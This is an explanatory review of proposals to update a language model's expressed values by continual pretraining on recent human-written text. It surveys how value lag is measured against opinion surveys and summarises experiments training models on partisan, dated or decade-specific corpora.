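# Continual pretraining on small recent human-written corpora as a way to update a language model's values

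## What a value refresh by continual pretraining would be

A value refresh is a proposed way to update a language model's attitudes. A developer would take an existing model, trained mainly on text from before 2023, and train it a little further on recent text that people demonstrably wrote. The extra training is called continual pretraining because it uses the same method as the model's original training. "Values" here means the positions a model takes on moral, social and political questions, as measured by its answers. These are called expressed values to avoid any claim about inner conviction. No published experiment appears to test the whole proposal, so the evidence for or against it comes from experiments on parts of it.

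### How developers build a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train the model by adjusting these weights in stages. For example, the Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, then using a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text.

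Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with the answers they want. In preference optimization, they train it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Producing the base model for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, including about a day and a half of midtraining. Post-training took another nine days.

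Developers use the word "midtraining" loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than the former and more than the latter, and that usually includes some general pretraining text. A value refresh of a base model would be much like midtraining on different text, so research on midtraining is directly relevant to it.

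Studies disagree on whether reinforcement learning changes far fewer weights than midtraining and supervised fine-tuning do. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) midtrained base models of 3 to 24 billion parameters on about 27 billion tokens. Midtraining changed more than 90% of the weights, and the reinforcement learning that followed changed about 5%. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning changes 85% to 94% of the weights. However, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the weights had changed in every post-trained version of one 14-billion-parameter model, including the one trained with reinforcement learning.

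The disagreement is probably about what counts as a change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a threshold of one percent of the standard deviation of the weights in the same block, and by that standard reinforcement learning changed no weights. The share of changed weights reaches 5% to 30% only at a much looser threshold. The size of the changes is a safer guide than the number of changed weights, and it was small, around 0.1% in relative terms when all the weights could be updated. Small changes can still affect behavior a great deal. When Runwal and colleagues added science text at midtraining, scores on a hard science test rose by 17 to 28 points during the later reinforcement learning. Counting changed weights therefore cannot settle whether a change of values in the base model would survive post-training.

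### The next-word loss and how it reaches opinions

Pretraining, midtraining and continual pretraining all minimize the same quantity. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of methods for updating language models, write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text and *P* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 0.10 adds 2.30 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.20, it adds 1.61. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, computed on the desired answers. The loss in preference optimization falls as the better answer becomes likelier relative to the worse one.

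The formula has no term for opinions, so training can change them only indirectly. Suppose that people writing today follow a sentence about working from home with approving words more often than people did in 2015. Training on their text makes the model more likely to produce approving words after such sentences. The same weights also produce the probabilities of "A" and "B" after a multiple-choice question on working from home, so if the change carries over from prose to questionnaires, its answer will change too.

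Continual pretraining on recent text may lower a model's loss without updating its values. Most tokens in a news article are grammar, names and facts, and training can lower the loss a long way on those alone. Only value-bearing text, which states or shows an attitude on a contested question, affects the model's attitudes, and some of it pushes them the wrong way, as when a novelist gives a bigot a long speech. A base model's predictions also reflect a mixture of writers. After training on a million posts from one forum, its answers may shift because the mixture has changed, even if nobody on that forum has changed their mind since 2022. That shift would look like a successful value refresh.

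A value refresh would also use continual pretraining for a purpose usually assigned to a later stage of training. Chen and colleagues recommend continual pretraining for refreshing factual and specialist knowledge, and leave changing preferences and norms to a later stage they call continual alignment.

### Why start from text before 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Since then, anyone has been able to produce fluent prose at almost no cost, and much of it has gone onto the web. Earlier text contains almost no machine-written prose of the modern kind, though it does include machine translation, template-written spam and the output of older models. Its date alone is good evidence that a person wrote it. This matters for values in particular because a model trained on the output of earlier assistants may pick up whatever attitudes post-training gave them and reproduce those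 attitudes as if they were the public's.

The drawback is that a corpus ending in 2022 has almost nothing on how people feel about living with chatbots, and on older questions it reflects the balance of opinion at that time.

The leading models of late 2026 do not have this gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page gives a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a web crawl running from about March 2013 to May 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for all four current Claude models, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives the same month for both the reliable-knowledge and training-data cutoffs of that slightly older model. These models were already trained on years of text from after 2022, so they don't need a refresh to include text from 2024.

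The remaining case is a model whose makers deliberately limit it to older text. TypewriterLM is the extreme example. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained it on 54 billion tokens of historical text with a cutoff of 1913, and restricted its instruction training to vocabulary from the historical documents. A model with a 2022 cutoff, chosen to keep the origins of its text clean, would be a milder version.

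The proposal is also useful when a model has been trained on plenty of recent text but nobody can be sure who wrote it. OpenAI states that it used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to make synthetic training data for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic (2026) lists text from other models among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Web crawls also unintentionally add whatever unlabeled machine-written text they pick up. A model can be current on the events of 2026 and still get some of its attitudes from other models. The published summaries do not show how large that influence is, if it exists at all.

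### The procedure

A full value refresh would have five steps.

1. Collect recent text and verify it, keeping only documents with some evidence beyond their style that a person wrote them without a language model. Record who wrote each one and when.
2. Mix in some of the model's earlier training text, a practice known as replay, to limit forgetting.
3. Train on the mixture with the next-word loss.
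4. Restore the assistant. The developer can repeat post-training on the refreshed base model, or try to reattach the old post-training by adding its stored weight changes to the new base.
5. Measure expressed values and general ability, before and after.

The third step is difficult partly because of the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually finish pretraining with a very low rate, and a model that resumes training at that rate adapts poorly. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) raised the rate, lowered it again and added replay. With models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters, this matched training from scratch on all the data while using a fraction of the computing. But their advice assumes at least 100 billion tokens in each phase, far more than a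 small verified corpus would contain.

Reattachment in the fourth step would save the developer most of the cost of post-training. Ibrahim and colleagues mention related earlier work that reused fine-tuned adapters (small add-on sets of weights) as a starting point for adapting an updated base model. Those adapters were still trained further, whereas reattachment would apply the old assistant's training to a new base unchanged.

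A convincing test would also need a second copy of the model as a control, trained on the same amount of human-written text from the same kinds of source, but from before 2023. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether recent attitudes or just more training on newspaper text had caused an effect.

### How to measure expressed values

Opinion surveys are the best-developed instrument because they come with dated answers from real people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA, a test of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. They gave a model each question and measured the probability it assigned to each answer letter as the next token. One example question, about guns, has four answers from "A great deal" to "Not at all" and a fifth option to refuse.

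As an invented example of such an item, suppose the model gives the four answers probabilities of 0.18, 0.36, 0.27 and 0.09, gives refusal 0.05, and spreads the last 0.05 over other words. Refusal gets a separate score, which is its share of the 0.95 given to the four answers and refusal together, or about 5%. Dividing the four answer probabilities by their sum, 0.90, gives the model's opinion distribution of 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. Suppose the public split 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 in the latest survey.

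Santurkar and colleagues compare the two with the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other when the answers sit at positions 1 to 4. Here 0.10 must move one place, from the second answer to the first, and 0.15 must move two places, from the third to the first. The work is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. Dividing by 3, the greatest possible distance on a four-point scale, gives 0.133. Simpler measures ignore the order of the answers, so that if everyone chose "A great deal", a model that always chose "A fair amount" would count as just as wrong as one that always chose "Not at all". The OpinionQA alignment score is one minus the scaled distance, averaged over all questions:

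$$\mathcal{A}(D_1,D_2;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\mathcal{WD}(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the two sets of answers, *Q* is the set of questions and *N* is the number of answers to a question, refusal aside.

Adding an older survey shows what a successful refresh would look like on this one item.

| | A great deal | Second answer | Third answer | Not at all | Distance from older survey | Distance from latest survey |
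|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, older survey | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Public, latest survey | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Model before refresh | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.133 |
| Model after refresh | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.033 |

The refresh changes which survey the model resembles more, from the older one to the latest. A model's value lag is the number of years between the survey it resembles most and the latest survey.

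The main weakness of the survey method is that it measures probabilities over answer letters, which is very different from how people use a model. Those probabilities can also depend on the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers. Santurkar and colleagues' findings held when they varied both, but a refresh might produce shifts small enough for wording and order to matter. A model can also score high without having any attitude. In the example, a model that gave every answer a probability of 0.25 would score 0.80 against the latest survey, and the nine real models scored between 0.66 and 0.82 against groups from very conservative to very liberal. Post-trained models can have the opposite problem and put nearly all their probability on one answer. One of OpenAI's models gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. OpinionQA also covers only the United States, in English.

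Political questionnaires such as the Political Compass are quicker. They convert agreement or disagreement with a list of statements into a position on a left-right scale, and sometimes on a second scale too. Very different sets of answers can produce the same position, and there is usually no dated sample of the public to compare that position with, so a shift left or right is weak evidence that a model's values have become more current.

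Scenario choices are the options a model picks when given a dilemma. The dilemmas come closer to the situations in which values matter, but few have been answered by a representative sample of the public in two different years, and an incidental detail of the story can change the model's choice.

Anthropic uses another design for political topics, with 1,350 pairs of requests for the same thing from opposite sides. A second Claude model grades whether both get equally good treatment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% with no added instructions. The test detects slant well, but a model with the attitudes of 2015 could pass it. Results also depend on instructions. Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of cases without added instructions and in 60.2% on Anthropic's own site, where it is always instructed to be even-handed. Anyone measuring a refresh would therefore have to keep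 the instructions the same.

With these instruments, evaluating the proposal means answering four questions. Does training on a modest amount of recent human-written text shift the values a model expresses, and in the direction public values have moved? Does the shift last through post-training? What does the model forget during the update? How much verified text and computing would the update take?

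## How far current models lag behind opinion surveys

A refresh is worth doing only if models' expressed values are out of date. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tried to measure how far out of date they are using the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries many of the same questions since 1981, in rounds known as waves. The researchers questioned existing models, without doing any training, and compared the answers with survey results from different years.

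### How the lag is computed

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) on 40 countries, each with at least three surveys between 1999 and 2023 (waves 4 to 7). It used the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which plots a country's values as a point on two axes. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and draws on questions about God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the qualities children should learn at home. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and draws on questions about happiness, trust, homosexuality, petitions and national priorities.

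For each question, the model estimated what share of a country's adults would choose each answer. Daryani and colleagues averaged ten such estimates and converted the result to standard deviations from the mean of all survey respondents, with higher numbers for more secular or more self-expressive answers. They then averaged the results on each axis. They processed the survey data the same way, so a model's point for a country can be plotted on the same map as the country's real points. The average country is 0.40 units from the center.

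The lag comes from the prompts that name a country but no year. For country *c* it is

$$L_c = t_{\text{latest}} - t_{w^*}, \qquad w^* = \arg\min_{w} \lVert m_c - s_{c,w} \rVert$$

where *m* is the model's point, *s* is the country's surveyed point in wave *w*, and *t* is the year of a survey. In the United States the surveys took place in 1999, 2006, 2011 and 2017. A model whose point lies nearest the 2011 one has a lag of six years, and the only other possible values are 0, 11 and 18. Daryani and colleagues averaged over 36 countries, leaving out four whose values had hardly moved.

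| Model | Mean lag in years (95% interval) | Median lag in years | Countries where the latest survey fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 (2.6 to 6.6) | 0 | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 (2.6 to 7.0) | 0 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 (4.0 to 8.1) | 5.5 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 (4.9 to 9.3) | 6.0 | 36% |

Two of the models have a median lag of zero because the latest survey was their best match in more than half the countries. Where models lagged, the average was about 10 or 11 years for each of them, which raises the mean lags.

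These numbers probably overstate how dated the models are. A lag cannot be negative, so an error in any direction can only raise the average. Based on the survey dates, picking one of each country's surveys at random would select the latest one about 30% of the time and give an average lag of roughly eight years. Claude Opus 4.8 did only slightly better.

The models' errors are also large compared with the changes between surveys. The two moves around Japan's sharpest turn total 0.24 units, while the four models misplaced Japan by 0.26 to 0.47 units. With errors this large, which survey is nearest to a model depends largely on the direction of the model's error.

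The models' errors don't always place countries closer to where they used to be. Most of the 40 countries moved toward the secular and self-expression ends of the map, so an out-of-date model should place them too low on both axes. Three of the models did place countries slightly too far toward the traditional end, but three of the four also placed them too high on self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12 units. Outdated information about the countries doesn't explain the self-expression error.

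The average distances still give some sign that the models match recent surveys more closely than older ones. Gemini's points were on average 0.155 units from the latest survey, 0.186 from the one before and 0.226 from the one before that. Claude's were almost equally far from the latest two, at 0.180 and 0.184.

### How much of the change the models capture

A second way to look for outdated values is to name a year in the prompt and see whether the model's estimates change as public opinion did. In the ten countries where opinion had moved steadily in one direction, Daryani and colleagues found that the models reproduced a median of 45% (Claude) to 68% (Qwen) of the change. The models usually got the overall direction right, but because most countries moved the same way, a model could do this without knowing anything about the country. To test whether the models captured when each country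 changed, the researchers shuffled each model's movements among the periods between surveys, which should worsen the match if the timing was right. Shuffling clearly worsened the match for Gemini, barely worsened it for Claude, and did not significantly worsen it for the other two.

Reversals are a harder test because a model can't match them by following the general drift. In six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), values moved one way and then turned back. Of the 24 country-model combinations, seven showed a sharp turn at the right survey, and only four of those also showed at least half the actual change. Claude placed Zimbabwe's reversal at the right time but showed only 19% of the actual change.

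*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) examined change question by question, so that opposite shifts would not cancel out in an average. It combined the World Values Survey with the International Social Survey Programme, another long-running set of national surveys, to build 10,360 pairs, each consisting of one question asked in one country in an earlier and a later year between 1985 and 2022. In France, for example, the share of people who agreed that we worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs fell from 46.5% in 2010 to 17.4% in 2020.

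Six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, estimated the full set of answers for both years. Saha and colleagues first dropped the quarter of question-and-country combinations where each model's knowledge was weakest, so that gaps in knowledge about a country would not count as failures to detect change. They then compared the predicted change with the actual change, using the same scaled Wasserstein distance as the opinion scores described earlier. The ranges below give the lowest and highest values across models.

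| Real change in opinion | Same prediction for both years | Median share of the change captured, other pairs | Agreement in direction (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (0.03 to 0.10) | 16% to 56% | 60% to 95% | 0.21 to 0.50 |
| Strong (0.10 to 0.20) | 12% to 46% | 38% to 50% | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| Very strong (0.20 or more) | 10% to 33% | 26% to 40% | 0.84 to 0.92 |

When opinion moved a lot, the models mostly got the direction right but the size badly wrong. The third column overstates their performance because it leaves out the pairs for which a model gave identical predictions. With those included, no model captured a median of more than 46% of the change in any row. However, the largest recorded changes are also the most likely to contain survey error. Saha and colleagues showed by simulation that sampling error is too small to explain the strong changes, but a change in fieldwork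 or translation could have exaggerated some of them. The models also predicted noticeable change in 30% to 36% of the pairs where opinion had stayed stable.

The gap is widest on political and economic questions. Among strong and very strong changes, the models were accurate for both years in 17% of pairs on democracy and political engagement and 20% on social inequality, compared with 40% on family. They got the direction of change right about half the time on democracy, inequality and work, which is no better than chance, and 94% of the time on family. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the reason, since democracy was among the most accurate topics where opinion had been stable.

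In the World Values Survey data, accuracy on large changes also varied by region. It was 35% for Western countries, 16% for the Middle East and North Africa, and 16% for South and Southeast Asia. The regional differences were much smaller in the other survey program.

Naming the year in the prompt did little in either study. Daryani and colleagues compared prompts with and without the year of the latest survey, and the average distance from the real position changed by less than 0.01 units for every model. This is a weak test, because a prompt with no year already suggests the present. Saha and colleagues also named earlier years and found that this made predictions worse about as often as better, except when opinion had changed very strongly. In those cases, naming the older year reduced the error by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers therefore can't count on fixing outdated estimates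 by naming the year, so retraining may still help.

When no year was specified, the models' estimates were closest to the newest survey in only 46% to 48% of cases. For this measure, Saha and colleagues reported a chance baseline for Llama-3.3-70B. With two surveys to choose from, the newer one fit best 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. With three or more, the newest fit best 36% of the time, against 31% by chance. The models lean only slightly toward recent opinion, which is roughly what the lag figures show once chance is allowed for.

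### The evidence that models match recent opinion best

An earlier study, Liu, Kaneko and Chu's *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), came to a more favorable conclusion. It compared models with waves 5, 6 and 7 on 75 questions common to all three and found the closest match with wave 7, the latest. Liu and colleagues suggested two causes but tested neither. One is that the people who rate answers during post-training reward the attitudes of their own time. The other is that the growth of social media has left more text from recent years. The first would be important for a refresh, because it would mean that current attitudes come from post-training and not from the text that a refresh changes.

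The result rests on a small and favorable selection of countries. For each model, Liu and colleagues kept only countries whose answers the model matched about as well as the average of all countries' answers did. That left six for GPT-5, including Japan, Argentina and Uruguay, and seven for DeepSeek-R1, most of them rich. They dropped three of their eight models because fewer than five countries qualified. They also used wave 7 to choose the countries, which biases the comparison toward wave 7.

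But the disagreement with the later studies is smaller than it looks, because Daryani and colleagues also found that the latest survey fit best when they averaged distances over all 36 countries. The lag appeared when they looked for the best match in each country separately. An average can favor the latest survey even when a large minority of countries, or even most, are closer to an older one.

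### Describing a public and taking a position

All three studies asked models to estimate how people would answer. A value refresh is meant to change the positions a model itself takes, which can differ from its estimates, just as a historian can accurately describe the views of 1950 without sharing them.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) compared four models' own answers to 101 World Values Survey questions with their forecasts of people's answers. For its own answers, each model was asked the questions in English with no mention of a country. It was then asked to forecast how a person from a particular country would reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts differed from the models' own answers by 0.21 to 0.26, and for all four models the forecasts were closer to the country's real answers. GPT-5.4's own answers were 0.34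 from the real answers, and its forecasts were 0.27 from them. A lag in a model's forecasts is therefore poor evidence of an equal lag in its own positions, where the lag could be larger, smaller or absent.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. In one test, each model answered in free text as a single respondent many times, and the researchers tallied the answers. The base models came closer to the public in every comparison. In the other test, each model estimated the public's percentages directly, and the post-trained versions were usually more accurate.

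The lag studies tested only models' estimates of public opinion, and mainly used post-trained models, whereas a refresh would act on the base model. This measure is also easy to fool, because a developer who added recent poll reports to the training text might lower the lag in a model's estimates without changing any position the model takes. To judge a refresh properly, researchers would have to compute the lag from the model's own answers, which none of these studies did.

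Grief-Albert and colleagues also question whether a model reflects any single period. Its estimates may blend several decades of text. For example, a blend of opinion from 2000 to 2020 could match a 2011 survey most closely and so show a lag of several years, even though nothing in the model corresponds to 2011 in particular. "Years behind" would then describe the problem only loosely, and a refresh would have to change the proportions of the blend.

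### Old surveys and recent training text

The surveys used to measure lag are themselves out of date. For most of the 40 countries, the latest survey was conducted between 2017 and 2020, so a model with no lag on the United States matches American opinion in 2017. *ChronoCulture* has no data after 2022 because the next wave of the World Values Survey had not come out. Neither study can show whether a model reflects opinion in 2025.

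If opinion in a country has reversed since its last survey, an up-to-date model might be closest to an earlier wave, and the formula would give it a lag of a decade. The six reversals show that this is a real possibility. Newer national polls would help, for countries that have them.

The four models that Daryani and colleagues tested were current in 2026, and their training text ran well past the latest survey in most countries. If having recent text in the training data were enough, the models' estimates should have matched the latest survey far more often than they did. Some of the shortfall is measurement error, but the models in both studies captured only a small share of the change, which also suggests that recent text alone is not enough.

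This is only modest evidence against a refresh. Ordinary pretraining mixes recent text with a much larger body of older writing, including years of commentary on earlier polls. A refresh would put the recent text at the end of training, where it would make up a far larger share of the data. Testing whether order and concentration make the difference would require experiments that vary the training text, which none of these studies did.

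## Experiments with human-written text from a particular group or period

No published study appears to have trained a current model on text that people have written since 2022 and measured its values before and after. The closest experiments use text from one political side, one news outlet or one period, mostly from 2020 or earlier. They can show whether a modest amount of human writing at the end of training changes a model's answers.

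### Text from one political side

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019, on six collections of text. Three came from news sites and three from Reddit, with a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a center collection from each source. The center Reddit collection came from forums that aren't about politics. The researchers describe all six collections as comparable in size, but their appendix gives figures only for Reddit. The token counts below are the number of posts multiplied by their average length.

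| Reddit collection | Posts | Tokens | Posts before January 20, 2017 | Posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 796,939 | 35 million | 237,525 | 558,125 |
| Center | 952,152 | 33 million | 417,454 | 534,698 |
| Right | 932,132 | 47 million | 374,673 | 558,400 |

Each collection is less than 0.001% the size of Olmo 3's pretraining text, though the models were trained on it up to 20 times.

The researchers measured values with the Political Compass, whose 62 statements yield a social score and an economic score, each from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). RoBERTa is trained to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one, so they gave it each statement, asked it to fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement", and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another model judged whether the reply agreed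 with it.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit text. Most shifts were far smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news changed its social score by 0.64 and its economic score by 0.90. Feng and colleagues suspect that the sources had different effects because political discussion on social media centers on social issues, while news covers more economics. If they are right, the sources chosen for a refresh would determine which values it updates.

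Changes of less than a point on a 20-point scale could be partly noise, because the models' positions were only moderately stable when the researchers reworded the statements and prompts.

They also tried to make RoBERTa politically extreme by training it on a larger amount of partisan text and for more passes. Its economic score stayed near the center, and its social score moved somewhat but stayed far from either end of the scale. This matters little for a refresh, which only has to reproduce a few years of change in public opinion, but it suggests that adding more text of the same kind may achieve little once a model has shifted.

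The shift also affected the models' performance on other tasks. Feng and colleagues trained copies of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labeled examples for every copy. The copy further pretrained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people and 86.2 on hate speech against white people. The copy further pretrained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0 and 86.9. The right-leaning Reddit text also lowered accuracy at detecting misinformation from 88.8% to 86.0%. Some of the political difference therefore survived supervised training, although this training was much lighter than the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

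In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) checked the results of this kind of training against a national survey. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets by committed Republicans and another on the same number by committed Democrats, about 100 million words each. The tweets ended on April 10, 2020, the day the survey began asking Americans to rate 30 people and groups. Each model completed sentences such as "Joe Biden is the" a thousand times, and a classifier scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative. The models' scores correctly predicted which party rated a person or group higher 97% of the time.

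That figure is less impressive when compared with simpler methods. Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30, so always answering "Democrats" would score 70%. Averaging the sentiment of real tweets that contained a person's surname or a group's name scored 93%. Much of the models' output was also copied, with 65% of the Republican model's completions and 70% of the Democratic model's matching tweets in the training text. Memorizing tweets about Anthony Fauci does not necessarily give a model an attitude to public health officials that would carry over to his successor. To reduce copying, Jiang and colleagues recommend fewer passes through the text, and the same advice would apply to a small verified corpus.

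### The same sources at different dates

Feng and colleagues divided all six text collections at January 20, 2017, the day of Donald Trump's first inauguration, and trained separate copies of each model on the earlier and later text. The starting model, kind of source and political leaning stayed the same while the date changed. This is close to the controlled test needed to evaluate updating a model's values with recent text.

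In most cases, the later text left the model further from the political center. That fits other evidence that American politics became more polarized in those years. An exception was RoBERTa trained on right-leaning Reddit text, where the later version was further left on economics. The researchers tentatively attributed this to anti-establishment feeling among right-leaning users.

However, the later half of the left-leaning Reddit text has more than twice as many posts as the earlier half, so some of the extra movement may come from extra training rather than the later date. The election may also have changed who was posting. The researchers did not compare the models with surveys from before and after 2017, so the experiment can't show whether the shift was the right size.

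The study closest to an actual refresh used a newer model and much shorter periods. In *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024) started from the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3. They trained a separate adapter for each of 35 weeks between November 2019 and June 2020, using an average of 385,000 tweets per week from a fixed panel of 21,576 British users. Training used only the next-word loss and no survey data, and took about 20 minutes per adapter on two processors. They then gave the model the question that the polling company YouGov asks Britons every week about their mood, and measured the probability of each answer.

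Fear peaked in both the model's answers and the survey when the government announced the first lockdown on March 23, 2020. Over the whole period, the model's answers correlated strongly with the survey for "scared", "sad", "happy", "frustrated", "bored" and "energetic". The correlation was weak for several other moods and strongly negative for "optimistic". A separate classifier that scored individual tweets also got optimism backwards, so the mismatch probably comes from the difference between what people tweet and what they tell a pollster. Updating a model's values this way could run into the same problem, since a model can learn accurately from its training text and still misrepresent the public.

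Moods are different from values, and during a pandemic they change much more in a month than views on abortion do in several years. Ahnert and colleagues also tried three opinion questions, on the National Health Service, Boris Johnson's performance and approval of the government, and considered the results a success. But for the first two they had only nine monthly surveys for comparison, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

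The correlations measure only whether two lines rise and fall together, not how high they are, so a model that badly underestimated the number of frightened people in every week could still score perfectly. The researchers tested significance by shuffling the weeks. This makes a slow trend look more significant than it is, because neighboring weeks resemble each other, especially after the three-week smoothing the researchers applied.

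In a preliminary experiment from the same work, with a higher learning rate and eight passes through the tweets, the training loss fell to about 2.6, compared with 3.4 in the main runs, but the match with the surveys became much worse. A developer who kept training until the loss stopped falling could therefore train too long. The researchers got better results by stopping after 350 steps, or roughly 4 to 9 million tokens based on their settings.

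They also trained adapters on 1,163 tweets with emotion labels, varying the shares of happy and sad tweets in steps of 10%. The probability of the answer "happy" rose almost linearly with the share of happy tweets, though it varied considerably across ten runs. This supports the assumption behind a refresh, that a model's answers follow the proportions of attitudes in the text it was last trained on.

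News text gives similar but weaker results. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (2023), Chu, Andreas and colleagues started with BERT, a 2018 model that also learns by filling in hidden words. They trained it further on one week of coronavirus coverage (384 articles on average) from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio. The researchers then compared the model's answers with those of people who named that outlet as their main news source in Pew surveys from March to June 2020. The correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the extra training.

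When the researchers counted only the exact answer word and not its synonyms, the correlation for the adapted models fell from 0.46 to 0.19. This scoring choice affected the correlation more than the training did. Anyone testing a value update should choose the scoring method in advance, because a method chosen afterward could create or hide an effect.

The same approach did poorly on consumer confidence, with an overall correlation of 0.10. The correlation was 0.38 for judgments of how the national economy had been doing, but negative for people's accounts of their own past finances. Chu and colleagues suggest that news coverage is most closely related to opinion when people have weak prior views, as with a new disease. Recent news may therefore be a better guide to attitudes on new questions, such as how to live with chatbots, than to attitudes on abortion or religion.

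### Text from whole decades

Text changes more over longer periods, which should make shifts easier to see. For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019. They took three assistant models, including Llama 3 70B, and trained a separate copy of each on each decade's novels. The models then completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", and GPT-4 sorted the completions. Llama 3 70B gave these answers.

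| Answer | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CEO is a woman | 8% | 4% | 8% | 4% | 12% | 12% | 22% |
| A woman's fiancé is of the same sex | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 10% | 12% |
| The mathematician is Black | 28% | 26% | 28% | 22% | 28% | 14% | 6% |
| The person defacing a monument is Muslim | 22% | 34% | 18% | 36% | 26% | 38% | 48% |

Each percentage comes from 50 completions, so the rise from 8% to 22% is a rise from four women to eleven. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20, and the researchers chose these four prompts from a set of 21. The fall in Black mathematicians more likely comes from which characters the novels contain than from a change in public attitudes. The researchers did not compare the results with surveys that could settle the matter.

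The amount of text was small, probably around 9 million tokens per decade. Madhusudan and colleagues report 7,772 segments of about 8,000 tokens for every decade, but that would mean almost a million tokens for each of the 64 novels from the 1950s. The figure is probably the total for all seven decades, or about 62 million tokens.

The models may already have been trained on many of these novels. Between 59% and 92% of each decade's books also appear in Books3, a collection that developers have used for pretraining. In a separate test with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the researchers trained one copy on novels from Books3 and another on novels outside it, and found no significant difference in how well the two copies learned names and places. This partly addresses a question the lag studies left open, because it suggests that text a model may already have been trained on can still change its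 output, at least for names and settings, when the model is trained on that text last and on its own.

The word "CEO" does not occur in the 1950s novels, yet the 1950s model gave answers about who a CEO would be, and 60% of those answers were men. The model may have gone beyond memorizing the novels and generalized from other bosses in them, but it may equally have used associations from its original training.

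Even if the trends are real, a refresh would have to detect a much smaller change, because a rise of 14 points in six decades is about one point every four years. Researchers counting completions would need about 10,000 completions of the sentence from each model to distinguish a change that small from chance. Reading the answer probabilities directly would avoid that sampling error, though not the variation among training runs that Ahnert and colleagues observed.

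*When More Data Is Not Enough*, an abstract from George Washington University, describes an experiment that trained BERT further on English text from single decades between the 1910s and the 2010s. The researchers compared the resulting models with surveys of attitudes to gender and with the share of women in different occupations. More text did not steadily improve agreement with the surveys, and the best agreement did not always come from text written in the same decade as the survey.

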